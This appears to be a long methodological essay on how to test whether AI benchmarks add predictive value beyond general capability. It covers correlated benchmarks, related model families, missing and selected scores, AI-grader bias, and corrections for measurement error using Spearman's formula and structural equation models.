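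Navasardyan and Davtyan assembled scores for 51 models on 12 benchmarks for physical AI, meaning models that reason about space, objects and what a robot could do with them. The average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.487, but two pairs correlated much more strongly. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which contain questions about positions, depth and counts in images, correlated at 0.876. Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, which require a model to point to a place in an image, correlated at 0.860. Replacing each pair with its average moved 22 models by three or more places in the overall ranking. A capability index built from such a suite would count the duplicated abilities twice.

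Navasardyan and Davtyan then took the first principal component of nine general language and vision benchmarks and removed it from the scores on each physical benchmark. The mean correlation between physical benchmarks, ignoring signs, fell from 0.487 to 0.250, and the number of pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 to 6 out of 66. The correlation between EmbSpatial and ERQA, a benchmark of planning and reasoning for robots, fell from 0.729 to 0.197. They conclude that general capability accounts for about half of what the physical benchmarks share.

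General capability may account for more of the correlation. The general axis is a noisy control, based partly on filled-in values for missing scores, so some general capability probably remains in the residuals. Also, the average absolute correlation can't fall to zero in a finite sample. With 51 models, it would be about 0.11 even if the scores were unrelated.

The two close pairs kept most of their agreement, at 0.784 and 0.801. Navasardyan and Davtyan infer that each pair measures one specific ability. That is plausible, but one pair, Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, contains the only two of the 12 tests that require image coordinates as answers; the other ten are multiple choice. A model that produces coordinates badly would do badly on both, however well it understood the scene. To separate these explanations, someone could ask the same pointing questions with marked locations as answer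 options.

### Is an unpredictable benchmark unique?

Navasardyan and Davtyan also predicted each benchmark from the other eleven. They left out one model at a time, fitted a regression to the rest and predicted the missing model's score. These predictions explained 72.7% of the variance in Where2Place but only 31.9% in RealWorldQA and 35.1% in RoboSpatial. They call the unexplained share "uniqueness" and attribute it to distinct information, but acknowledge that noise could also produce it.

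Their published figures allow a rough check on one kind of noise, the chance involved in which questions a benchmark includes. In the KR-21 formula, the error variance is p(1 − p)/k, where k is the number of questions and p is the mean accuracy. For RealWorldQA this is 0.68 × 0.32/765, or 0.00028, so the error has a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Questions | Mean score | SD across models | SD of question noise | Variance from question noise | Variance not predicted |
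|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where2Place | 100 | 42.3 | 19.8 | 4.9 | 6% | 27% |
| RoboSpatial | 350 | 50.5 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 8% | 65% |
| RealWorldQA | 765 | 68.0 | 9.0 | 1.7 | 4% | 68% |

Question noise evidently explains little of the unpredictability. Where2Place has far fewer questions than RoboSpatial or RealWorldQA, yet it is the most predictable of all 12 benchmarks. The noise estimates would be too low if many questions shared an image or a quirk. But for question noise to account for all the unexplained variance, RoboSpatial's 350 questions would have to be equivalent to only about 43 independent ones, and RealWorldQA's 765 to about 39.

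That leaves several explanations besides a distinct ability. One is error in the regression, which has eleven overlapping predictors and fewer than 50 models. When Navasardyan and Davtyan were choosing a smaller suite, they regressed RoboSpatial on eight other benchmarks across 27 models and got an R² of 0.816. Much of that could be overfitting, but the usual adjustment for the number of predictors lowers it only to 0.73, which leaves about 27% of the variance in RoboSpatial unexplained rather than 65%. The two estimates could differ because of the choice of models as well as the method, and neither is precise.

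Inconsistent prompts or rules for extracting answers could also add errors that more questions can't remove. Of the 564 scores, 405 came from published sources and 159 from Navasardyan and Davtyan's own runs, and they found that some published values conflicted. Some models may also have trained on data resembling one benchmark but not the others, which would create repeatable differences that look like a separate ability. To distinguish noise from ability, Navasardyan and Davtyan recommend repeated runs with different prompts, random seeds and extraction rules.

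Even a distinct ability might predict nothing of interest. None of the 12 benchmarks measures success on a physical robot, so the audit can't establish incremental validity for any of them.

### When the test and the outcome overlap

A test can be distinct from every control measure and still show a false increment because it shares something with the outcome, such as the agent software in the earlier example. A better capability index can't remove that increment, so the fix has to come from how the tests are designed.

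Two tests overlap most obviously when they share questions. BBQ, for example, produces both an accuracy score and a bias score from the same answers. A model's luck on those questions affects both scores, so using one to predict the other would partly measure that shared luck. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing the two sets of tasks before testing any models, removing duplicates and adaptations, and calculating the two scores from separate answers.

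Answer formats and test harnesses can cause similar trouble. In the study by Desai and colleagues, the harness limited answers to 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) on several benchmarks, which was too short for models that wrote an explanation before answering. On one benchmark, Llama-2-70B gave no answer that the software could score. If a planning test and its outcome had both used this limit, such models would have failed both, and their failures would have looked like evidence that planning matters. Evaluators can avoid this by measuring the outcome in a different format and with different software. They should also report unscorable answers separately from wrong ones.

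AI graders are harder to replace, because human graders are slow and expensive. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models grading other models overstated the accuracy of those weaker than themselves and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. They overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. If one grader marks both the planning test and the long tasks, models that share its mistakes will get inflated scores on both.

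The best remedy is to score the outcome without an AI grader, for example by running the program a model wrote or by having people grade at least a sample. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* used human ratings of 300 responses as its main outcome and AI ratings of all 2,500 as a secondary one, because AI graders might share biases with the models they rate.

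A panel of AI graders is a weaker remedy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of ten such graders correlated at 0.206 on average, so the panel provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent graders (10/(1 + 9 × 0.206)). Choosing graders from different model families did not eliminate the shared errors.

Overlap in training data is the hardest kind for outsiders to detect. *Task Contamination* (2023) searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two early chat models built on LLaMA, and found examples of the tasks researchers used to test them. It concluded that even small sets of such examples can improve performance. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that a developer can't detect contamination from the usual training measurements, because scores rise just as they would if the model had improved. Its suggested remedies include withholding versions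 of the benchmark and writing new test questions after the developer has collected the training data.

For the planning team, this means writing new long tasks after the models' training data were collected, and making them look different from the planning test. If some developers had trained their models on tasks resembling both the old long tasks and the planning test, the increment should shrink on the new tasks. If that training had taught a planning skill that carries over to unfamiliar work, the increment should mostly remain, and the team would have no reason to call it contamination.

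The team could also borrow an idea from the multitrait-multimethod matrix: build a factual recall test with the same software, answer format and grader as the planning test, and add it to the regression alongside the index. If the planning test then added nothing, the original increment probably came from the shared method or from general capability that the index had missed. The regression couldn't distinguish between these explanations, but either way the team would no longer have evidence that the increment reflected planning ability.

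## AI models as a sample: few, related and selected

The planning team's significance test treated its 100 models as 100 independent observations. Unlike 100 strangers taking an exam, AI models are often related. A developer may offer one model at several levels of reasoning effort, other people may fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), and models from one developer often share training data. If a base model happens to be good at both planning and long tasks, its variants probably will be too, and the team will count one coincidence several times.

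Large collections of models can contain very few independent ones. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) uses 143 models that all descend from one checkpoint, or saved version, of Qwen 2.5-7B. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examines 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which fall into only six unrelated groups. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* chose benchmarks with scores for more than 100 models, which it describes as a requirement for valid factor analysis. The 143 Qwen descendants would meet that requirement even though they all come from one checkpoint.

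### The design effect

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance that lies between families rather than within them. If it is 0, variants of one base model differ as much as unrelated models do. If it is 1, they are identical. For families of m models,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

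The effective sample size is the number of models divided by the design effect. It is how many independent models would estimate an average equally precisely. Suppose the team's 100 models are 25 base models in four configurations each, with an ICC of 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, so the effective sample size is about 36. Adding more configurations of the same base models would hardly help, because with this ICC the effective sample size cannot exceed 25/0.6, or about 42.

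A regression needs a slightly different calculation. The ICC in the formula becomes the product of two ICCs, one for the planning scores after removing the index and one for the regression's errors in predicting long-task success. If the first is 1, because all four configurations of a base model are equally good or bad at planning for their index scores, and the second is 0.6, the effective sample size is again 36. If both are 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.08 and the effective sample size is 48. Here is what happens to the team's partial correlation of 0.21:

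| Effective sample size | t | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.02 to 0.39 |
| 48 | 1.5 | −0.08 to 0.47 |
| 36 | 1.2 | −0.13 to 0.51 |

The increment is no longer significant in either of the lower rows.

The team should estimate the ICC from its own data rather than use a published figure for how similar models are. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports a median correlation of 0.71 within 12 families of sibling models and 0.50 between providers. These correlations measure how far two models' scores move together when the benchmark's questions change, not how similar the models' true scores are. Because siblings' scores tend to move together, averaging them won't remove much of the error that comes from the choice of questions.

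### One row per base model, or whole families

The simplest remedy is to keep one model per base model. When families differ in size, this can even make a simple average more precise. Suppose 40 of the 100 models are variants of one base model and the other 60 are unrelated. With an ICC of 0.6, a simple average over all 100 is only about as precise as one over 10 independent models, because one base model gets 40% of the weight. Keeping only one of the 40 variants would leave 61 independent models.

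Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard on which each row is a base model at one reasoning setting. His main analysis used 96 rows, and keeping only the best configuration of each base model left 89. Removing those seven rows raised the first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 90.2%. Zhu had predicted that adjusting for release date would lower this share by at least 15 percentage points. It fell by 14.9 points with all the configurations, just short of his prediction, but by 24.1 points with one row per base model.

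Zhu originally planned to use base models but made configurations his main analysis, so he reports the prediction as not met. The duplicates may not fully explain the change, because the estimate was already very imprecise, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7 points. In the same study, a test of how well other benchmarks predicted scores for professional work gave nearly the same result with configurations as with base models.

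Discarding variants wastes information about differences within a family. The team can keep them with a bootstrap that resamples whole families. It draws 25 families at random, with replacement, takes all the models in each, and recomputes the partial correlation. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval that accounts for the resemblance within families. This works poorly with only a handful of families, since every resample is drawn from those same few.

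To test prediction, the team can leave out one model family at a time, fit the regression to the others and predict the missing family's scores. Leaving out one model at a time is too lenient if its siblings stay in the data. *M-GATE* (2026), a grammar benchmark, provides evidence that siblings share weaknesses. Its builders selected questions that had tricked a panel of five models, one each from Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek. To see whether this disadvantaged the panel models' families, they rescored each family on the questions that had tricked at least two of the other four panel models. Meta's models gained 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07. The effect persisted when they excluded the panel models themselves.

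All of these methods require the team to decide what counts as a family. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) uses the fine-tuning links that developers record on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. By that rule, Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B belong to different families, because each is its own base model. Some links also go unrecorded. *Independence Tests for Language Models* compared models' parameters and found strong evidence that miqu-1-70b, a leaked Mistral model, is related to Llama-2-70B. Nobody outside the companies can compare the parameters of closed models. Merged models, which average the parameters of several parents, don't fit into a single family.

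Grouping models by developer is more cautious, and there is little evidence so far that the team needs larger groups. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compared developers' relative strengths across types of task. Some pairs looked alike, such as Google and Meta, whose models were stronger in creative writing and weaker in coding and mathematics. But the average similarity between developers was −0.048, close to the −0.051 found after randomly shuffling developers within each type of task.

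### Useless tests that raise R²

A small sample also makes useless tests look useful. The regression weights fit the sample's accidents as well as its real patterns, so R² rises a little whenever the analyst adds a test. If k tests have nothing to do with the outcome, their expected R² across n independent models is

k/(n − 1)

For three useless tests and 30 models, this is 3/29, or about 0.10. The team could report that its three new tests explain a tenth of the variance in long-task success, even though they would explain none of it in a new sample.

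Adjusted R² corrects for this on average:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

An R² of 3/29 gives an adjusted R² of exactly zero. In the invented example, adding the planning test to the index raises ordinary R² by 2.2 percentage points and adjusted R² by about 1.8. With the same correlations in a sample of 30 models, adjusted R² would rise by 0.5 points.

The adjustment assumes independent rows. If a useless test gave the same score to all four configurations of each base model, and the regression's errors had an ICC of 0.6, the gain expected by chance would be about 2.8 times the amount the formula corrects for.

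Adjusted R² also doesn't account for tests that the analyst tried and dropped. Suppose a team tries ten useless tests on five outcomes. At the usual 5% threshold, it should expect two or three significant increments among the 50 analyses. If the analyses were independent, it would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of analyses, which here gives 0.001. The planning test's increment has a p-value of about 0.035 even if all 100 models are independent, so it would be significant only if it were the single analysis the team had planned. The team should report all 50 analyses, because readers need the total to apply the correction.

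### When the sign depends on the level

The planning team compares models with one another. Someone might instead compare checkpoints of one model during training, or the tasks that one model attempts. These comparisons address different questions, and their results can have opposite signs.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes three models on planning puzzles and tests each one three times along the way. The invented scores are percentages:

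| Model | Planning: early, middle, late | Long-task success: early, middle, late |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 30, 35, 40 | 24, 22, 20 |
| Medium | 50, 55, 60 | 44, 42, 40 |
| Large | 70, 75, 80 | 64, 62, 60 |

Models with higher average planning scores do better on long tasks, with a correlation of 1 across the three averages. Within each model, the correlation is −1, and long-task success falls two points for every five points gained on planning, perhaps because the puzzles make the model worse at using tools. An analyst who pooled all nine rows would get a correlation of 0.94 and might advise the developer to continue the training, even though it lowers long-task success.

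The relation across tasks could differ again. A model may write its longest plans for the hardest tasks, so longer plans could be associated with failure even if planning helps on every task. A buyer choosing between models needs the comparison across models. A developer deciding what to train needs to know what happens within a model, and someone monitoring a deployed agent needs to know which of its tasks are likely to fail.

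Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, used partial correlations to test whether a checkpoint that did unusually well on one unfamiliar dataset would also do unusually well on another. They fine-tuned four sizes of OPT and three of OLMo2, two families of open models, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each model trained on examples from one of two datasets. At successive checkpoints, they measured accuracy on that dataset and on seven others that differed from the training data in various ways.

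Better checkpoints tend to do better on every dataset, so Boglioni and colleagues controlled for accuracy on the training dataset. They computed the partial correlations separately for each model, so differences in size and quality between models could not produce these correlations.

They found no general pattern. The partial correlation between two datasets could be strongly positive for one model and negative for another, and the correlations did not get steadily stronger with model size. An earlier study by Sun and colleagues had compared how different datasets ranked several fine-tuned models, without controlling for model size or accuracy on the training dataset. Those rankings could agree largely because some models were better overall.

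A noisy control is unlikely to explain the changes of sign, because it would usually push the partial correlations upwards. Chance is a more plausible explanation for some of them, because each setting had only three training runs and neighbouring checkpoints in a run are closely related. The study also covers only one kind of task and no model larger than 32 billion parameters. It still gives a good reason not to assume that an increment found across models will also appear within a single model.

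### Seven hundred pairs of 38 models

Some studies compare pairs of models, which makes the sample look much larger than it is. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models, which form 703 pairs. They asked whether models that produce text in different ways are less likely to make the same mistakes, which matters to anyone using one model to check another.

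Their main measure used file compression. Two texts with similar patterns compress well together, so a pair that compresses poorly suggests that different processes produced them. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, measured the compression distance for every pair, and regressed out the distance between versions with their bytes shuffled. The outcome was how much more often than chance two models gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks.

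Capability could explain an association between the two, because weak models make more mistakes and so have more chances to share them. Tieman and Markou therefore controlled for the pair's average accuracy, which they call its capability level, and for the gap between the two models' accuracies. They also controlled for semantic distance, an existing measure of how much the responses differ in meaning.

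| Controls | Mean partial rank correlation with shared failure |
|---|---|
| Capability gap | −0.037 |
| Capability gap and level | −0.148 |
| Capability gap, level and semantic distance | −0.216 |

The last row is a claim of incremental validity, but the estimate depends heavily on how the analysis controls for capability. It was −0.143 using ranks, the preferred method because the relation was not linear, and −0.026 with a linear control on the raw accuracies. Accuracy and shared failures also came from the same benchmark answers, so luck on those questions affected both a control and the outcome.

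Tieman and Markou did not treat the 703 pairs as independent, since each model appears in 37 of them. They give a formula for the variance of an average over all pairs of M models:

4σ²(model)/M + σ²(pair)/[M(M − 1)/2]

Here σ²(model) is the variance that each of the two models contributes to a pair's value, and σ²(pair) is the variance specific to the pair. The first term shrinks only as the number of models grows. In their data, differences between models accounted for 59% of the variance in ranked compression distance and 61–85% of the variance in the ranked outcomes. With a share of 60%, the average over 703 pairs would be about as precise as an average over 31 independent pairs.

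They therefore resampled models instead of pairs for each benchmark, drawing 38 models with replacement, forming all the pairs among them except those that matched a model with itself, and recomputing the partial correlation. They repeated this 2,000 times. In simulations with no true association, the resulting 95% intervals excluded zero 3% of the time, so the method seems, if anything, slightly cautious.

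The estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the intervals from resampling models excluded zero on only four. The main reported interval, from −0.309 to −0.122, instead treats the ten benchmark estimates as independent, even though they all use the same 38 models and the same compression distances, so it probably understates the uncertainty about other models. Resampling models also ignores that some models belong to the same family, and the 38 include two configurations of one GPT-5.6 model. The result is promising, but 38 partly related models are a small sample for an association of this size.

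### Which models have all the scores?

The planning team's regression can include only models that have a planning score, an index score and a result on long tasks. These models are unlikely to be a random sample. Long tasks are expensive to run, so evaluators tend to choose new and prominent models, and developers can choose which results to publish.

Zhu's leaderboard snapshot contained 548 configurations. He kept the 421 with scores on at least eight of 13 benchmarks, but only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks in his main analysis. Three benchmarks of professional and agent work caused most of the shortage. They each covered 112 to 121 configurations, while the other nine each covered more than 400. Zhu calls the sample a convenience sample of frontier systems and limits his claims to it. He had planned to check how sensitive his results were to the missing scores, but did not.

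How missing scores distort the results depends on why they are missing. If evaluators choose models only by their index scores, and the relations are linear, the regression weight on the planning test will still be correct on average. The correlations and R² will usually fall, because the chosen models differ less from one another. If developers withhold poor long-task results, selection depends on the outcome. That usually pulls the weight towards zero, and the sample gives no sign that poor results are missing.

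Selection also happens before a model reaches the leaderboard. Yang and Chen cite evidence that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on one platform before a release and submitted the best. The best of 27 scores is partly due to luck. Yang and Chen calculate that, because the variants are similar, the 27 need the same correction for luck as 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on the degree of similarity. If such scores enter the planning team's index, they overstate some models' capability more than others', which makes the index a noisier control.

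Filling in the gaps can create a different error. If the team replaces each missing planning score with the value that the index predicts, those models will have planning residuals of exactly zero, and the planning test will seem to add less than it does. Multiple imputation avoids this by filling each gap several times with plausible values, generated from the outcome and the other scores with random scatter added. Another method, full-information maximum likelihood, fits the statistical model to whatever scores each AI model has. Both methods assume that the available scores account for which ones are missing, and that assumption fails if developers hide bad results.

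The team can at least compare the models that have every score with those that don't, using release dates and scores on the benchmarks that were run on nearly all of them. If the models with every score are newer and stronger, as they probably will be, the increment describes frontier models and may not hold for the rest. Better still, the team could draw a random sample of base models from the whole list and pay to run the missing tests.

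## Correcting for measurement error

Even with a random sample of unrelated base models, the planning team's index would measure general capability imperfectly. But if the team knows roughly how much measurement error the index has, it can estimate what the regression results would have been with a perfect index.

### Spearman's correction

Charles Spearman published the basic method in 1904. Random error shrinks a correlation by a known factor, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, so the analyst divides by that factor:

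corrected r(XY) = r(XY) / √[rel(X) · rel(Y)]

Psychometricians call this disattenuation. In the invented example, the planning test and the index each have a reliability of 0.8, and long-task success has no measurement error. The correction raises the correlation between the planning test and the index from 0.640 to 0.640/0.8 = 0.80. The index's correlation with long-task success rises from 0.716 to 0.716/√0.8 = 0.80, and the planning test's rises from 0.572 to 0.64. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.64 − 0.80 × 0.80 = 0. The increment disappears, which is the correct result because planning has no effect of its own in the hidden structure.

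The correction works only if errors average out to zero and the errors in one score are unrelated to those in the other. The reliability must also be estimated on the same version of the test and the same kind of models as the scores being corrected. A reliability of 0.88 from a mixture of old and new models would be far too high for a group of frontier models in which the true reliability was 0.22. Rank correlations, which are common in AI research, cause a smaller problem. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that the correction is exact for ordinary correlations but only approximate for rank correlations.

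A poor estimate of reliability can push a corrected correlation outside the possible range. In *Measured or Real*, Li and Ni (2026) studied two measures of how hard an image is for a neural network to learn. They correlated the measures within each of 100 classes of about 500 images, and estimated reliability from two training runs. Some of the estimates were close to zero, and dividing by them produced correlations beyond ±1 in 70 of the 100 classes. The largest was about 24,000. Li and Ni prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the correction has an infinite mean squared error even if researchers estimate the correlation and the reliabilities from separate runs. In practice, this matters when samples are small and reliability is low.

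Some researchers set corrected correlations that fall outside the possible range to ±1, as *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) does. This brings the values into range but doesn't make them accurate. In one of Li and Ni's simulations, with 50 cases and reliabilities of 0.2, the mean squared error was 0.52 with this method and 0.12 with no correction.

Li and Ni instead correct a correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then divide by their upper confidence limits. In the same simulation with 500 cases, this method reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 50 cases, it made no correction 87% of the time.

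Correcting too little for measurement error is cautious for a single correlation but not for an increment. If the planning team left the index's correlations uncorrected, it would be assuming that the index has no measurement error, which is the assumption most favourable to the planning test. Using an upper limit for the index's reliability errs in the same direction. A team worried about a false increment should pay more attention to the lower limit.

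### The break-even reliability

A team that doesn't know the reliability of its index can still calculate how low it would have to be to explain away the increment. After Spearman's correction, the numerator of the partial correlation is

r(XY)/√[rel(X) · rel(Y)] − r(XZ) · r(ZY)/{rel(Z) · √[rel(X) · rel(Y)]}

The second term contains rel(Z) without a square root because Z appears in both of its correlations. Taking out the common factor gives

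{r(XY) − r(XZ) · r(ZY)/rel(Z)} / √[rel(X) · rel(Y)]

which is zero when

rel(Z) = r(XZ) · r(ZY) / r(XY)

This is the break-even reliability, the reliability of the control measure at which the corrected increment is zero. It does not depend on the reliabilities of X and Y, which affect the size of the corrected increment but not its sign, as long as the errors are uncorrelated. For the planning team, the break-even reliability is 0.458/0.572 = 0.80.

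Here is the corrected partial correlation for several assumed reliabilities of the index, with long-task success free of error:

| Assumed reliability of the index | Planning test at 0.8 | Planning test free of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.34 | −0.24 |

The 0.21 in the top row is the team's original result. Reporting it without a correction amounts to assuming that both tests are free of measurement error.

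The formula uses only three correlations, so readers can apply it to a published claim even if the paper reports no reliabilities. A break-even value of 0.5 would be reassuring for most indices, but at 0.95 a little noise could account for the whole increment.

The estimates fall quickly as the assumed reliability drops, so a deliberately low assumption can also mislead. If the team assumed a reliability of 0.7 when the true value was 0.8, it would wrongly conclude that planning ability was a handicap. If it assumed a value below about 0.62, the corrected partial correlation would be less than −1, which is impossible.

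Sampling error makes the break-even value uncertain. With 100 independent models, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.65 to 0.98. The corrected increment would be statistically significant only if the team could defend a reliability of about 0.98 or more. If the team knew that both reliabilities were exactly 0.8, its corrected estimate would be zero, with an interval from roughly −0.37 to 0.37, about twice as wide as the interval for the uncorrected estimate.

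### Structural equation models

A structural equation model (SEM) combines the correction with the regression. Suppose the team has three planning tests and three general benchmarks. Its model would be

planning score = λ · P + error (one equation for each planning test)

general score = λ · G + error (one equation for each general benchmark)

Y = b(P) · P + b(G) · G + remainder

P is planning ability and G is general capability, which can correlate in the model. Each score has its own loading, λ. The analyst fits all the equations together to find the values that best reproduce the observed correlations among the six scores and the outcome. The ability-level claim is that b(P) is above zero.

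Having several scores for each ability lets the analyst estimate how well each one measures it. If three standardised benchmarks have nothing in common except general capability, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. It follows that

λ₁² = r₁₂ · r₁₃ / r₂₃

This is the share of the first benchmark's variance that comes from general capability. Unlike split-half reliability, it excludes variance specific to that benchmark as well as random error, so it is the right number for correcting a control. If all three correlations were 0.58, general capability would account for 58% of the variance in each benchmark and, by the Spearman–Brown formula, 81% of the variance in the average of the three.

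When each ability has only one score, the analyst can't estimate the score's measurement error from the correlations, so she has to assume a reliability. She fixes the error variance at (1 − reliability) times the variance of the score, then fits the model. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the fit over a range of assumed reliabilities. For one planning score and one index, this method gives the same corrected estimates as the table above and also provides standard errors.

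Researchers with many items for a construct sometimes combine them into a single score. *Genesis or Evolution of Gender Differences*, a study of how people process scientific information, averaged the items for each construct and fixed the error variance of each average using a reliability estimated from those items. This keeps the statistical model small, which could help an AI evaluator who has hundreds of questions but few AI models to test.

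### A reanalysis of 60 behaviours

Westfall and Yarkoni compared SEM with ordinary regression on data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires, the NEO, which measures the "Big Five" traits, and the HEXACO, which measures six traits. The participants had also reported how often they did 400 things, such as playing chess or yelling at a stranger. Other researchers had grouped these into 60 kinds of behaviour.

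In personality theory, extraversion, conscientiousness and openness are supposed to be the same traits in both questionnaires, so neither version should predict anything that the other doesn't. HEXACO's emotionality and agreeableness are supposed to be similar but not identical to the NEO's neuroticism and agreeableness. The sixth HEXACO trait, honesty-humility, should predict something that the other five don't.

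With ordinary regression, both versions of a trait seemed to make separate contributions to many of the behaviours. This happened for all five pairs of traits, including the three that were supposed to be identical. SEM gave a different picture:

| Trait | Separate contributions expected? | Result with SEM |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, conscientiousness, openness | No | Almost none remained |
| Neuroticism and emotionality | Yes | Many remained for both versions |
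| Agreeableness | Yes | Many remained for the NEO version, few for the HEXACO version |
| Honesty-humility, beyond the Big Five | Yes | Some behaviours, much as with regression |

The pattern mostly agrees with the theory, which is some evidence that SEM removed the right increments, but nobody knows which increments are real. SEM also has trouble detecting separate effects of two traits that are almost the same, so it may have removed a few real increments along with the false ones.

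Westfall and Yarkoni then acted as if they had only a total score for each trait, and used these scores to predict illegal drug use. Neuroticism and emotionality made significant contributions if their assumed reliability was at least 0.5, which is easy to believe. The two versions of agreeableness did so only if their reliability was at least 0.92, but the reliabilities estimated from the items were 0.73 and 0.79. For honesty-humility the threshold was 0.78. Estimates of its reliability ranged from 0.66 to 0.79 and averaged 0.74, so the evidence for its incremental validity was weak at best.

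These thresholds mark where the result stops being statistically significant, which happens before the estimate reaches zero. A break-even reliability is therefore a more lenient test.

### How many models the correction needs

Westfall and Yarkoni also used simulations to find how many cases an SEM needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real increment. They measured the focal ability without error and made the confounding strong: the confounder correlated 0.7 with the focal ability, and had a partial correlation of 0.7 with the outcome. The approximate numbers of cases were:

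| True partial correlation | Control free of error | Control reliability 0.8 | Control reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | Probably tens of thousands |

With the SEM, a noisier control makes it harder to estimate how much confounding to subtract, so the standard error grows, whereas in ordinary regression it usually makes a significant result easier to get. The SEM's false-positive rate was about 5% when the control's reliability was 1 or 0.8, and little more than 10% when it was 0.4.

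The correction requires far fewer cases when confounding is weaker. When Westfall and Yarkoni replaced both values of 0.7 with 0.3, detecting a partial correlation of 0.2 took about 200 cases at a control reliability of 0.8 and 300 at 0.4. AI benchmarks are probably closer to the 0.7 case because they correlate so strongly with general capability. Error in the focal test, which these simulations left out, would increase the required sample sizes further.

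Few AI datasets are large enough. Zhu had 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. By extrapolation from the table, 96 independent models and a control reliability of 0.8 would give an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of about 0.4, a very large increment. His wider set of 421 configurations would be just large enough to detect 0.2 if they were independent and had all their scores, but they are not independent and some scores are missing. Earlier factor studies that he cites used 29, 60 and 591 models.

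*AI Cartography* covers over 4,000 leaderboard entries, more than the 2,300 needed even with a very noisy control, but many are fine-tunes, merges or compressed versions of a small number of base models. *Integration of Moderation and Mediation in a Latent Variable Framework* repeats a common rule of thumb that 100 cases is the minimum for SEM and 200 is a medium-sized sample. A team that followed this rule would probably still miss an increment of 0.2.

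### Making better use of the available models

Adding questions or repeating runs is easier than finding hundreds of new models. Both reduce random error in the index and let the team estimate how much remains, but neither reduces or measures specific variance. Suppose the index in the invented example had a split-half reliability of 0.95, but general capability accounted for only 80% of its variance. If the team used 0.95 in the correction, it would report a partial correlation of 0.22 when the true value is zero.

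Estimating reliability from repeated runs can be even more misleading. With deterministic scoring, a model gives identical answers each time, so it appears to have a perfect reliability of 1. Li and Ni therefore vary the wording of the instructions and the order of the answer options instead of repeating the same prompt.

Using several different control benchmarks is the best of these options, because the team can then estimate how much of the index's variance comes from general capability. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, for example, a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models. If the remaining variance were uncorrelated across benchmarks, that factor would account for about 97% of the variance in their average. With a control that good, noise in the index would be unlikely to explain most sizeable increments.

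The 97% figure is too high if the benchmarks share an answer format or a grader. If several of them require planning, the factor would also include some of the ability the team wanted to study.

Analysts also disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu describes one study that found three in 27 tasks and another that found eight in 44 benchmarks, while his own main analysis retained only one. He points out that the number depends on both the data and the rule for keeping factors. A planning score might improve prediction after controlling for one general factor but not after controlling for three, so the team should report both results.

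#### When errors are correlated

Shared errors can make the corrected result less accurate than the original. In the earlier case where the planning test and the index used the same grader and their errors correlated at 0.5, the true partial correlation was zero and the uncorrected estimate was 0.09. Applying Spearman's correction with the true reliabilities of 0.8 would give −0.44. The shared errors raise the correlation between the two scores, and the correction enlarges this increase as if it reflected overlap between the abilities.

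Errors that the planning test shares with the long tasks have the opposite effect. If a common software problem added 0.05 to their correlation, a false increment of 0.16 would remain after correction.

Preventing shared errors is usually better than modeling them. In Li and Ni's image data, the errors of the two difficulty measures correlated at 0.28 when both came from the same training run, so they took each measure from a different run. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* used separate documents for its two measurements. A structural equation model can also include a correlation between particular errors, but estimating it requires several scores per ability.

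#### Models of individual questions

An item-level model uses every answer instead of a total score. In the version that *AI Cartography* fitted, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / {1 + exp[−(a · g + c · s − d)]}

where g is general ability, s is an ability specific to the benchmark, and d depends on the question's difficulty. The values of a and c set how strongly the question depends on each ability. *AI Cartography* estimated how these abilities changed with model size as part of the same analysis, with an allowance for differences between contributors. The planning team could add long-task success to a model of this kind, so that uncertainty about each model's abilities carried through to the estimated increment.

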